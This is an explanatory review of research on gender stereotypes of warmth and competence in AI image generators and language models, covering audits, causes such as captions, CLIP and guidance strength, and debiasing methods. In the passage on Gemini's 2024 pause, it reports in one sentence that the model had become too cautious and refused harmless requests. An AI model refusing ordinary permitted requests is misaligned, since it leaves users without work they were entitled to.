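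Changing a measure after seeing the data lets researchers pick one that gives the result they want. That risk seems modest here, because the planned measure had clearly failed, other researchers had already validated the new one on yearbook photographs, and the result went in the predicted direction. The new measure also depends on mouth width, since a narrower mouth produces a larger angle for the same drop. If the generators gave women narrower mouths, part of the 2.6-degree gap would reflect face shape rather than smiling.

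The choice of generator mattered more than gender for all three cues. It accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in head tilt, compared with roughly 3 percent for gender. Men from DALL-E 3 smile, while women from Midjourney almost never do, so a viewer comparing the two would probably find the man warmer. The stereotype appears only in comparisons between women and men from the same generator.

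### Pictures of people at work

Earlier audits looked at these cues in pictures of occupations. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) covers 15,300 pictures from DALL-E 2, 100 for each of 153 jobs. Women were more likely than men to be smiling and to have their heads pitched down, especially in jobs held mostly by women. Both differences were larger than in Google Images, so DALL-E 2 exaggerated a pattern already present in pictures on the web.

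The smiles fit the stereotype that women are warm. The lowered heads are harder to interpret, because lowering the head made people look more dominant in the experiment. But that experiment used neutral faces, and a lowered head may have a different effect on someone who is smiling. People pictured at work may also be looking down at a patient or a keyboard.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) also found differences in facial expression in pictures of occupations from DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. But Midjourney's pictures had almost no smiles in 2025, which suggests that such results can go out of date quickly or depend on whether the prompt names a job.

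Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) make a more detailed comparison in *The Digital Mirror*. In spring 2024 they asked DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 1.0 for four pictures of each occupation on a list drawn from Finnish employment statistics. The prompts named the job but not the gender. They discarded pictures without a usable face, which left 602.

The researchers used thematic analysis, a qualitative method that involves attaching short descriptive codes to each item, grouping the codes into themes, and checking the themes against the full set of material. Their codes covered gender, expression, gaze, signs of ageing, and clothing. They grouped these into two themes. The "warm female persona" was young and smiling, while the "analytical male persona" was older and more serious.

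| | Ideogram, women | Ideogram, men | DALL-E 3, women | DALL-E 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pictures | 53% | 47% | 13% | 87% |
| Smiling | 75% | 33% | 67% | 28% |
| Smiling, in jobs held mostly by women | 82% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Focused expression | 16% | 39% | 23% | 49% |
| Wrinkles or grey hair | 19% | 45% | 3% | 22% |

Jobs explain some of the gap in smiling. Nurses and receptionists smile at people as part of their work, and Ideogram drew most of its women in such jobs. When Leppälampi and colleagues looked only at jobs in which women are the majority, the gap shrank from about 40 percentage points to 32 in both generators. In Ideogram's images, the gap was also roughly 30 points in the remaining jobs, so the mix of jobs probably accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

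The result for DALL-E 3 is less certain because it is based on 39 women. In jobs where women make up 60 to 90 percent of the workforce, the model drew only seven women, and two of them smiled, a lower rate than among the men. Nearly all of the model's gap in smiling between women and men comes from jobs in which more than 90 percent of workers are women.

### What can the themes show?

Thematic analysis is good at finding patterns that nobody planned to measure. A researcher who had planned only to count smiles would not have noticed that just four of the 192 women had grey hair, or that Ideogram gave its older women jewellery and carefully styled hair. The method can also rule patterns out. Leppälampi and colleagues dropped gaze as a theme because they saw no evidence that it differed by gender. In their example of warmth, a woman beams at the camera while one of the men treats a patient.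 Her gaze makes the example more striking, but this difference in gaze isn't typical of the whole set.

The theme names imply more than the codes support. The researchers defined warmth as smiling, so "warm" in "warm female persona" only restates the finding that women smiled more. "Analytical" is a larger inference, because a focused expression shows concentration, and a person can concentrate without being good at the job.

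Grey hair is even more ambiguous. Leppälampi and colleagues take it as a sign of experience, which is plausible in a picture of a professor. But Americans in research by Fiske and colleagues saw elderly people as warm and incompetent, which would make grey hair a sign of warmth and incompetence instead. How old the man looks and what he is doing probably determine whether viewers see an expert or a kindly old man.

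The people who chose the themes also coded the pictures, and they could see each person's gender while judging the expression. They report no measure of agreement between coders. This matters little for toothy smiles, which are hard to miss, but a coder choosing between "neutral" and "focused" could read the same expression as concentration in a man and calm in a woman. The smile counts are therefore the most reliable part of the study, and the claim that men look analytical is the least reliable.

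### Would equal numbers change this?

Women made up 53 percent of the people Ideogram drew and 13 percent of those DALL-E 3 drew. By this usual measure Ideogram did far better, and its share of women broadly followed real employment. Yet the gap in smiling was almost the same in both generators. Odds ratios calculated from the published figures show that the odds of a woman smiling were 5.8 times the odds for a man in Ideogram and 5.3 times in DALL-E 3.

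Correcting the numbers alone could even make the association easier to see. In DALL-E 3's pictures, only 26 percent of the smiling people were women, because there were so few women. Suppose that its developers balanced the genders and left the expressions alone, so that 66.7 percent of women and 27.6 percent of men still smiled. The share of smiling people who were women would then be

66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 27.6) ≈ 71 percent

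Ideogram's pictures already show this result, also at 71 percent. Equal numbers can also hide differences in status. When the researchers added "professor" or "student" to some of the occupations, women made up 30 percent of Ideogram's professors and 55 percent of its students.

The warmth stereotype seems to show more in how generators draw women than in how often they draw them. In Weinmann's study, adding "warm" to the prompt did not produce more women. But when the prompt named only a gender, the women had stronger smiles than the men in both generators that regularly drew smiles. The competence stereotype seems to show more in how often generators draw men. Adding "competent" sharply increased the number of men, while the evidence from men's appearance is indirect and comes mainly from the size of their faces.

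Women also smile more than men in real portraits, including a century of American yearbook photographs, so a generator that copied photographs accurately would show the same difference even if it didn't associate women with kindness. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that there is no census of character traits to compare images with. Photographs can serve as a benchmark for smiles, though, and the audit of DALL-E 2 used them that way. The studies of newer generators did not, so they show a gender difference but not whether the generators exaggerate it.

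### Asking viewers directly

The simplest test would be to have people rate generated images of men and women for warmth and competence, but very little published work does this. Lee's *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* summarises a 2026 study by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck that assessed warmth and competence in AI-generated ratings, stories and pictures. The study found larger stereotypical differences between women and men in ChatGPT's output than in content made by people. Lee's summary does not report results separately for the three kinds of output, so the overall result could come mostly from the text.

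In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), viewers rated male, female and neutral faces designed to look high or low in competence. They rated the high-competence faces as more competent for every gender, but the low-competence faces were also blurrier, which may have affected the ratings. The faces came from reverse correlation, a method that averages people's choices among randomly altered versions of a face to reveal what they imagine, so the results concern people's mental pictures of a competent manager rather than what a text-to-image model draws.

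In the largest recent study with human raters, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, the generated faces were rated more attractive on average than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. This complicates any test of warmth or competence, because people tend to see attractive faces as more competent and trustworthy. If a generator made its women more attractive than its men, the women might seem more competent for that reason alone, which could hide a stereotype in their pose or expression. Three automated measures of attractiveness disagreed about which gender scored higher, so it isn't clear which gender the effect would favor.

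Raters' own stereotypes are another problem, since they may see a woman as warmer than a man with exactly the same expression. Alvero's team faced a similar difficulty with race and dealt with it by comparing generated faces with photographs within each racial group. The same method would work for gender:

added warmth gap = (generated women − generated men) − (photographed women − photographed men)

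Raters might, for example, give generated women 5.2 for warmth and generated men 4.4, but photographed women 4.8 and photographed men 4.3. The gap is 0.8 points in the generated pictures and 0.5 in the photographs, so the generator has added 0.3. Subtracting one gap from the other removes any fixed advantage that raters give to women. The photographs would need to be comparable to the generated pictures, because almost any generator would look biased when compared with passport photographs, in which people don't smile.

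## Where does the association come from, and what changes it?

Each step in producing a picture can strengthen or weaken the link between a trait word and a gender. Developers train the generator on pictures with captions. When a user types a prompt, the product may first rewrite it. A text encoder then turns the words into numbers, and a sampling procedure uses those numbers to turn random noise into a picture. Researchers have mostly studied these steps with occupations, so many conclusions about traits such as "intelligent" or "caring" are inferred from results for occupations such as "engineer" and "nurse".

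### Captions leave out what seems normal

A generator learns "intelligent" from pictures whose accompanying text contains that word or a similar one. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) distinguishes descriptions, which record what a picture shows, from captions, which explain it or add to it. A description of a portrait of Michelle Obama might mention that she is seated and looking at the viewer, while a caption might give her full name and birthplace. Intelligence isn't visible in a photograph, so the word probably enters the training data as a comment that reflects the writer's opinion of the person or of what kind of person the word suits.

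The most direct evidence would be a count of the women and men whose pictures are captioned with each trait word. Such a count is possible for Stable Diffusion because its training data come from LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) made a similar count for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They found reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and omit what they take for granted. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones.

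This matters because a prompt for "a person" most resembles captions that don't mention gender. Suppose the data contain 100 pictures of intelligent women and 100 of intelligent men, and caption writers mention gender at the same rates as for mechanics. The captions without a gender word would then describe 32 women and 70 men, so 69 percent would describe men even though the full data are balanced. Reporting bias could produce the warmth half of the stereotype in the same way if writers find a caring man more remarkable than a caring woman. It is less clear that they find an intelligent woman more remarkable than an intelligent man, since most Americans tell pollsters that the sexes are equally intelligent.

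Image generators may also associate a trait with a gender because of the activities they use to illustrate it. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated about 3.2 million images with five open models, using prompts that covered activities, places, objects and occupations, but not traits. Women made up about 88 percent of the people shown in baby care and 82 percent of those volunteering, but only 8 percent of those maintaining cars. A generator that illustrates "caring" with someone holding a baby will therefore show mostly women, whether or not it associates the trait itself with women.

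Developers can change the balance of men and women in the training data, sometimes by accident. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing sexual and violent pictures sometimes led to models that drew more men and fewer women. OpenAI added a correction for this. For the next version, it loosened its broad filters, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

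Both changes concern how often the generator draws women in general. In the 2025 tests by Weinmann's team, DALL-E 3's baseline portraits showed women and men almost equally often, but adding "competent" to the prompt still reduced the share of women.

### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the gender bias in its data. For each occupation, they compared how far the generated pictures and the training pictures were from an even split:

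amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

In one example, women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 percent of those in the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 percentage points. However, women make up 40 percent of the training engineers whose captions state a gender and 10 percent of those whose captions don't. Since the prompt doesn't state a gender either, the second group is the fairer comparison, and it shows no amplification.

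The average for all the occupations fell in the same way as the researchers made the comparison fairer. These figures are for version 1.4.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions with no gender word | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompt, with no gender word | 4.35 |
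| Any caption, with the caption itself as the prompt | 0.68 |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model nearly mimics its training data when the prompts match the training captions. The last row is an easy test because many of those captions state the gender, and the generator produced the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions with no gender word, the figure was 2.05 points. The 4.35 points in the fourth row are closer to what users would see, since few people write prompts that match training captions.

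The wording of prompts in trait studies may also increase amplification. Most of these studies asked for portraits, and "a portrait photo of" an occupation had the highest amplification of the four prompts tested. It was 8.72 points even after both corrections, compared with 1.11 for "a photo of the face of". For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

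The dispute matters for finding a remedy. If most of the apparent amplification comes from a mismatch between captions and prompts, developers could reduce it by rewriting the captions, which is one of the researchers' suggestions. The researchers' choice of training captions makes no difference to someone who asks for an engineer and gets nine men in ten pictures.

### What CLIP associates with trait words

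Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP had already learned its associations from other web pictures and captions. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes how these biases can carry over into generated pictures. Seshadri's team could not isolate CLIP's contribution because CLIP's training data are not public.

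Researchers can still test which faces CLIP associates with a word by using the baseline-corrected score described earlier, called the cosine difference:

Δ(face, trait) = cos(face, "a photo of a [trait] person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The gender gap for the trait is the average Δ for men's faces minus the average Δ for women's faces. Suppose a man's face scores 0.23 with "intelligent" in the caption and 0.20 without it, while a woman's face scores 0.25 and 0.24. Her face matches the "intelligent" caption better, but the word adds 0.03 to his score and only 0.01 to hers. The gap is 0.02, which means CLIP associates "intelligent" more with the man.

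Hausladen and colleagues, who used artificial faces that differed in one feature at a time, found that men scored clearly higher than women for positive agency, which covers words such as "powerful" and "wealthy", and for negative communion, which includes dishonesty. Competence and warmth scores did not split as cleanly by gender. Competence scores fell with age for White and Black women but stayed roughly constant for men. Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most.

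CLIP therefore links men with power and unpleasantness more clearly than with ability. This fits the finding that words such as "rude" and "dishonest" produce men more consistently than kind words produce women. But this association doesn't easily explain why "competent" produced so many men in 2025. The study also covers only one version of CLIP, and the patterns were much less clear in two collections of ordinary photographs, where pose, lighting and expression varied freely. A generator may use CLIP's numbers differently, since it learns its own way of turning them into pictures.

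One way to alter this step is to find the direction in CLIP's numbers that runs from "woman" to "man" and remove it from the prompt. If e is the prompt's embedding and g is a gender direction of length 1, the edited embedding is

e′ = e − (e · g)g

With e = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0, 1), the result is (0.6, 0). Real embeddings are more complicated, and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) treats bias as spread over several directions. Its tests also check whether the edit removes too much. If it does, a generator asked for "a man who works as a nurse" may draw a woman, because the edit has deleted the gender the user specified.

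### How guidance turns a leaning into a majority

Many generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. In classifier-free guidance, it makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is

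guided prediction = prediction with empty prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction with empty prompt)

The number w is the guidance strength. At 0 the generator ignores the prompt, at 1 it uses the ordinary prediction, and at higher values it follows the prompt more closely but produces less varied pictures. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2.

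In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by how well the prompt fits it, raised to the power w. If the prompt fits all pictures of men equally well, and all pictures of women equally well, this gives

odds of a man = odds of a man with an empty prompt × (fit to men ÷ fit to women)^w

Suppose an empty prompt produces as many women as men, and a trait is 1.5 times as likely for men. At a strength of 7.5, the odds that an image shows a man are 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1.

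| Guidance strength | Odds of a man | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 7.5 | 20.9 | 95% |

This calculation also works in reverse. In the 2025 tests, adding "competent" to the prompt multiplied the odds of a man by about 9. At a strength of 7.5, a ratio of 1.34 would produce that effect, since 1.34^7.5 is about 9. The three generators in those tests may have used other settings or methods, but a large effect in the pictures can come from a much weaker association in what the model learned. At the same strength, a ratio of 1.1 in favour of women would double the odds of a woman for "warm person". "Warm" had no visible effect, which is some evidence that those generators barely associated the word with women, or that its two meanings shifted the odds in opposite directions.

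Guidance can create a majority of one gender even when the trait fits both equally well on average. Suppose that "intelligent" has a fit of 0.2 with every picture of a woman, 0.3 with half of the pictures of men and 0.1 with the other half. The averages are equal, so a guidance strength of 1 produces an even split. At a strength of 7.5, the best-fitting pictures dominate, and 91 percent of the results are men. For this reason, Kim and colleagues require the whole range of fits to be the same for each group, not just the average.

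Real samplers only approximate these figures, because they apply the formula to a noisy, unfinished picture at every step and the combined steps don't produce exactly the ideal distribution. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the effect directly, using 33 occupations and five guidance strengths. In FLUX.2, the share of women for a typical occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points between strengths of 1 and 5. Most of the change was at the low end, so a user who lowers the strength from 7.5 to 5 should expect little improvement.

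Stronger guidance also increased male majorities more often than female ones. The researchers compared low and high guidance strengths for 25 occupations, each with four prompt wordings. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority in 96 percent of cases for jobs held mostly by men, but in only 40 percent for jobs held mostly by women. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75 and 71 percent.

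Kim and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the empty prompt, which leans towards women in both models. Guidance pushes the picture away from what the empty prompt would produce, and so towards men. In the ideal case, if an empty prompt gives 60 percent women and a trait prompt gives an even split at a guidance strength of 1, the trait prompt gives 93 percent men at 7.5. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the imbalance shrank in both models, which supports this explanation. It may help explain how Stable Diffusion XL could draw mostly women for "person" and no women for "competent person", although the researchers did not test that model or any traits.

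Their remedy, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt separately for each request. In FLUX.2, it reduced the variation across guidance strengths from 15.9 points to 8.4. But at the worst strength, the share of women was still 36 points from an even split on average, equivalent to 86 percent of images showing one gender. Guidance is therefore only part of the cause, and the rest was already in the model.

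### Hidden changes to the prompt

Companies can also change the results without retraining the model, by altering its input. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a measure for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said users were 12 times more likely afterwards to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting percentage, since a rise from 1 to 12 percent and one from 8 to 96 percent are both twelvefold. It also doesn't separate gender from race.

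The measure did not clearly help with trait prompts. Both Fraser's group and Naik and Nushi still got mostly images of men from DALL-E 2, although the measure may not have applied to the services they used.

In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) tested DALL-E 3 with occupations and found far more women than men in most cases. They noticed that OpenAI was making hidden changes to their prompts and suggest this as the reason. In the Finnish study from spring 2024, 87 percent of the people the same model drew for occupations were men. Differences in the jobs tested could explain part of this gap, but so could a change in the hidden instructions. Results from studies that report only the typed prompt may therefore reflect a company's temporary settings as much as the model. A language model that rewrites prompts can also add stereotypes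 of its own.

Adding variety without regard to the request can cause errors. In February 2024, three weeks after the Gemini app began making pictures of people, Google paused the feature. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts that clearly called for something specific, such as a historical setting. Raghavan added that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. According to Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches.

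The prompts that embarrassed Google asked for particular historical groups, which can be depicted inaccurately. Most trait prompts don't carry this risk, because a person of any gender can fit "an intelligent person". Variety is therefore safer for plain trait prompts, provided the product can recognise when a user has specified something else.

### Writing the gender into the prompt

Users can add a gender to a prompt, and hidden rewriting may add one for them. Naik and Nushi tested prompts that combined a gender with an occupation, generating 250 pictures for each prompt and classifying them with software. DALL-E 2 mostly produced pictures of the specified gender. About 5 percent of its pictures for "male childcare worker" and "male primary school teacher" showed women, a rate low enough that classification errors could account for much of it.

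Stable Diffusion ignored the stated gender far more often.

| Prompt | Pictures of the other gender |
|---|---|
| Male administrative assistant | 60% |
| Male receptionist | 53% |
| Male housekeeper | 25% |
| Female police officer | 24% |
| Female roofer | 19% |
| Male paralegal | 18% |

These failures contrast with the 98 percent success rate in Seshadri's test, which also used an early version of Stable Diffusion. The prompts in that test were captions the model had trained on, so the gender and the job had already appeared together. The model may fail on rarer combinations because its training data contains too few examples of them. If so, "an intelligent woman" should work well, because the phrase is common, but neither study tested this.

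Naik and Nushi also compared the quality of the pictures using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the visual features of generated pictures are from those of real ones. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Scores were generally lower when the stated gender was the one already common for that job. For DALL-E 2, the scores were 201 for "announcer", 164 for "male announcer" and 237 for "female announcer".

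FID penalizes a set of images for lack of variety as well as lack of realism, so the worse scores don't necessarily mean that the women looked less realistic. DALL-E 2's female announcers were mostly East Asian, and Naik and Nushi suggest that low variety was one of the main causes of the worse scores. In this case, specifying a gender fixed the gender imbalance but introduced an ethnic one.

### Which debiasing methods work for traits?

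Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce gender bias inside the generator, but most tests cover occupations.

| Method | What it changes | Prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| StayFair | the empty prompt used in guidance | 33 occupations |
| *Bias Is a Subspace* | the text embedding | occupations |
| *FairImagen* (2025) | the text embedding | 120 professions |
| DeCoDi | the path from noise to picture | nurse, firefighter and CEO |
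| FairGen | the predicted noise, using a record of earlier pictures | ten subject areas, including personality traits |

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeCoDi, a method that steers the diffusion process away from regions associated with the biased version of a concept. The method needs very little extra computing, but it was tested on only three occupations, a narrow basis for conclusions about other prompts.

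*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the only method in the table whose test prompts included traits. It uses a language model to write a male and a female version of each prompt. The difference between the generator's noise predictions for the two versions gives a direction in which to push the picture. FairGen also records how many women and men the generator has already drawn for similar prompts, and pushes towards whichever gender is underrepresented.

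FairGen's memory lets it keep count, so it can stay closer to the target than random assignment would. If a program chooses each person's gender by a coin toss, a set of ten pictures will be split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Kang and colleagues report a 68.5 percent reduction in gender bias on Stable Diffusion 2. That figure isn't specific to personality traits, so the method may have worked better or worse for them than for jobs.

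Other methods avoid a fixed list of prompts. *DebFilter* (2026) filters gender, age or both from the generator's response to a prompt, without retraining, and uses a parkour athlete as an example. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) uses no gender labels. Its program groups similar-looking pictures into clusters, then steers the generator towards an even spread across them. This could suit trait words, which have no obvious list of groups to balance. But for "a warm person" the clusters might separate thick jumpers from smiling faces, and balancing those would not balance gender.

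Success in reducing bias for occupations is a poor guide to success for traits, partly because the starting bias differs. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) covers three models and includes 30 personality prompts, with words such as "kind", "reliable" and "intelligent". All three models drew only one gender for 14 of the 40 profession prompts, but for none of the personality prompts. In Stable Diffusion 3, personality was the least biased category. Across all categories, 40 percent of the prompts leaned towards men in one model and towards women in another, so a correction designed for one model could worsen the bias in another.

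Plitsis and colleagues found direct evidence that debiasing can fail when users add a description. They ran their prompt search on two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with a retrained text encoder and the other with DiffLens, which adjusts the generator while it produces an image.

| Average share of men | Original | Retrained encoder | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
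| Prompts found by searching for male-leaning descriptions | 91% | 76% | 67% |

DiffLens overcorrected on ordinary prompts, but the search still found gender-neutral descriptions that produced mostly men. These often used words like "focusing" and "thoughtful", which are closer to traits than to job titles. Typical users would see a smaller effect, but the result shows that a generator can look balanced on a list of occupations and still associate concentration with men.

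### Ambiguous or varied pictures?

All of these methods need a target, and no statistics can provide one for traits. Hutchinson and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a picture has to settle what the prompt leaves open. They call the two approaches mentioned at the start *Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out* and *Ambiguity In, Diversity Out*.

Under the first approach, the picture should be as vague as the prompt. A generator asked for "an intelligent person" could draw a stick figure, blur the face or show someone from behind. This works for a single picture, and nobody has to decide which groups to include or in what proportions.

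Its main weakness is that a clear photograph of a face usually conveys a gender, which a sentence can easily omit. A picture that hides the face is of little use as a portrait. Viewers may also assign a gender to an ambiguous figure. When researchers forced vision-language models to guess the gender of faceless figures, the models mostly answered "male". If people do the same, ambiguous pictures would hide the stereotype without weakening it.

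The second approach returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings of the prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues consider this generally more practical if the product can show several pictures at once. Developers then have to decide how to measure variety and which possibilities to include. Four pictures can show two women and two men, but they can't also represent every age, ethnicity and style of dress.

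A product that returns one picture at a time can show a mix of men and women only across many requests. Each user would still see one man or one woman, and couldn't tell from that whether the generator was biased. Companies could check the balance in their records, but outside researchers would have to repeat the prompt many times.

Variety can also produce a stereotype by chance. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a portrait of a Black woman and the phrase "an angry person". Neither is offensive alone, but together they can repeat a stereotype of Black women as angry. Similarly, a generator that draws women half the time for "gullible" would be balanced, but some users would receive only a picture of a gullible woman. DALL-E 2 avoided this by drawing only men for the word.

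For "a boss", Hutchinson and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a set that includes varied faces, stick figures and people whose features are hidden. Both approaches also require the generator to keep whatever the user did specify. A request for "a warm grandmother" should always produce an older woman, while "a warm person" leaves age and gender open.

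## Do language models make the same association?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text rather than pictures. Those that researchers have tested reproduce part of the stereotype. They fairly consistently describe women as warmer and men as more agentic. The evidence that they treat men as more able is weaker, partly because many tests count words for agency, such as "confident" and "assertive", as competence. Most of the tests used models that companies have since replaced.

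### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers found gender associations in simpler language programs years before ChatGPT. These programs, called word embeddings, give each word a list of numbers, as CLIP does for captions. The numbers are calculated from the words that tend to appear near that word. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The test is similar to the image version described earlier. They applied it to GloVe, an embedding made from about 840 billion words of web text.

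To test career and family, they took eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words such as "salary" and eight family words such as "wedding". Each name w gets an association score, and the effect size d compares the scores of the two sets of names:

s(w) = average cosine similarity to the career words − average cosine similarity to the family words

d = (average s for men's names − average s for women's names) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the names

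Here is an example with four names and invented similarities.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Amy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Lisa | 0.21 | 0.23 | −0.02 |

The men's names average 0.08 and the women's names average 0. The standard deviation is about 0.045, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

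Even a tiny difference can produce a large d, because d measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate. If every s were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8. In this example, the women's names also lean neither way, so the whole effect comes from a link between men and careers. The value of d alone doesn't show this, which is a serious drawback when testing a stereotype about both men and women.

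The table compares the results for GloVe with those of people who took the implicit association test.

| Association | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 (38,797 people) | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 (28,108 people) | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 (83 people) | 1.24 |

The association has the same direction in every row, but the effect sizes aren't comparable because they depend on how much individuals differ for people and how much words differ for GloVe. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

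None of these word lists measures warmth or competence. Having a career is different from being good at something, and the link between men and careers may partly reflect who does which jobs. In the same embedding, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women.

### Warmth and competence as directions

Two years before they tested image generators, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) used word embeddings to build scales for warmth and competence in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*. They started with seed words from psychology, such as "friendly" and "sincere" for warmth and "smart" and "confident" for competence, along with words for the opposites. They averaged the embeddings in each set to get reference points for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence. They then used a matrix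 calculation to convert the embedding of any other word into two coordinates, one for warmth and one for competence.

They checked the scales on 3,159 words that were not among the seeds. The best embedding put 85 percent of the warmth words and 86 percent of the competence words on the correct side, but another put only 73 percent of the competence words there.

The researchers then placed 24 social groups on the two scales, using words that online workers had written as stereotypes of each group. About two-thirds of the groups fell in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted. "Male" scored as cold and competent, and schoolgirls scored warmer than schoolboys.

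This supports using the scales for measurement, but it is not evidence that the embedding itself contained the stereotype, because people had supplied the words. The words for "male" included "dominant" and "aggressive", which describe assertiveness, and the seed words for competence also mixed assertiveness with ability.

### Filling in a missing word

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, tested the models' own associations. They used the 16 pairs of opposites from the agency-beliefs-communion model and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that predict a hidden word in a sentence. One of their measures works like a baseline prompt:

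score = log (probability of the trait when the sentence names the group ÷ probability of the trait when the group is hidden)

If "confident" is twice as likely after "That man is" as when "man" is hidden, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the score didn't compare the two probabilities, common words such as "poor" could seem to fit every group. The researchers also designed a sensitivity test, which calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change for the trait to become its top prediction. A smaller change means a stronger association.

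They compared the scores with ratings of 25 groups by 133 Americans, who judged how American society sees each group. The best match, from RoBERTa with the sensitivity test, had a Kendall's tau of 0.199, meaning that about 60 percent of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A version of WEAT adapted to such models reached only 0.02 on RoBERTa, another reason to be careful with large WEAT scores.

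People rated men much higher than women on agency. *SODAPOP* (2022) reports averages of 81.4 for men and 46.8 for women on the scale from powerless (0) to powerful (100). However, Cao and colleagues' overall match between the models and people covers all 25 groups, including religions and nationalities, so it doesn't show how closely the models reproduced this gender gap. The agency traits also leave out ability, as they did in the image tests.

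### Letters for Kelly and Joseph

Chatbots made it possible to study whole documents written by language models. For *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had them write recommendation letters. In two of the letters, ChatGPT described a student named Kelly as well liked, with good interpersonal skills, and Joseph as a natural leader.

Their smaller experiment used 120 letters that ChatGPT wrote from prompts giving little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. They counted words from nine lists and calculated odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that a type of word was more common in letters for men.

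| Type of word | Odds ratio, men compared with women |
|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Most of the differences fit the stereotype, but the difference for ability words is small. Its odds ratio is 1.08, so if ability words made up 5 percent of the words in women's letters, they would make up about 5.4 percent in men's. Wan and colleagues call the differences significant, although they ran no significance test on these figures because there were so few letters.

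The larger experiment is better evidence. The researchers took biographies from Wikipedia and made versions that differed only in name and gender, then asked for a letter based on each. This produced 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a smaller open model. They used a classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences in each letter. For both models, the share was higher in letters for men than in letters for women, and the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 10⁻²⁵ for ChatGPT).

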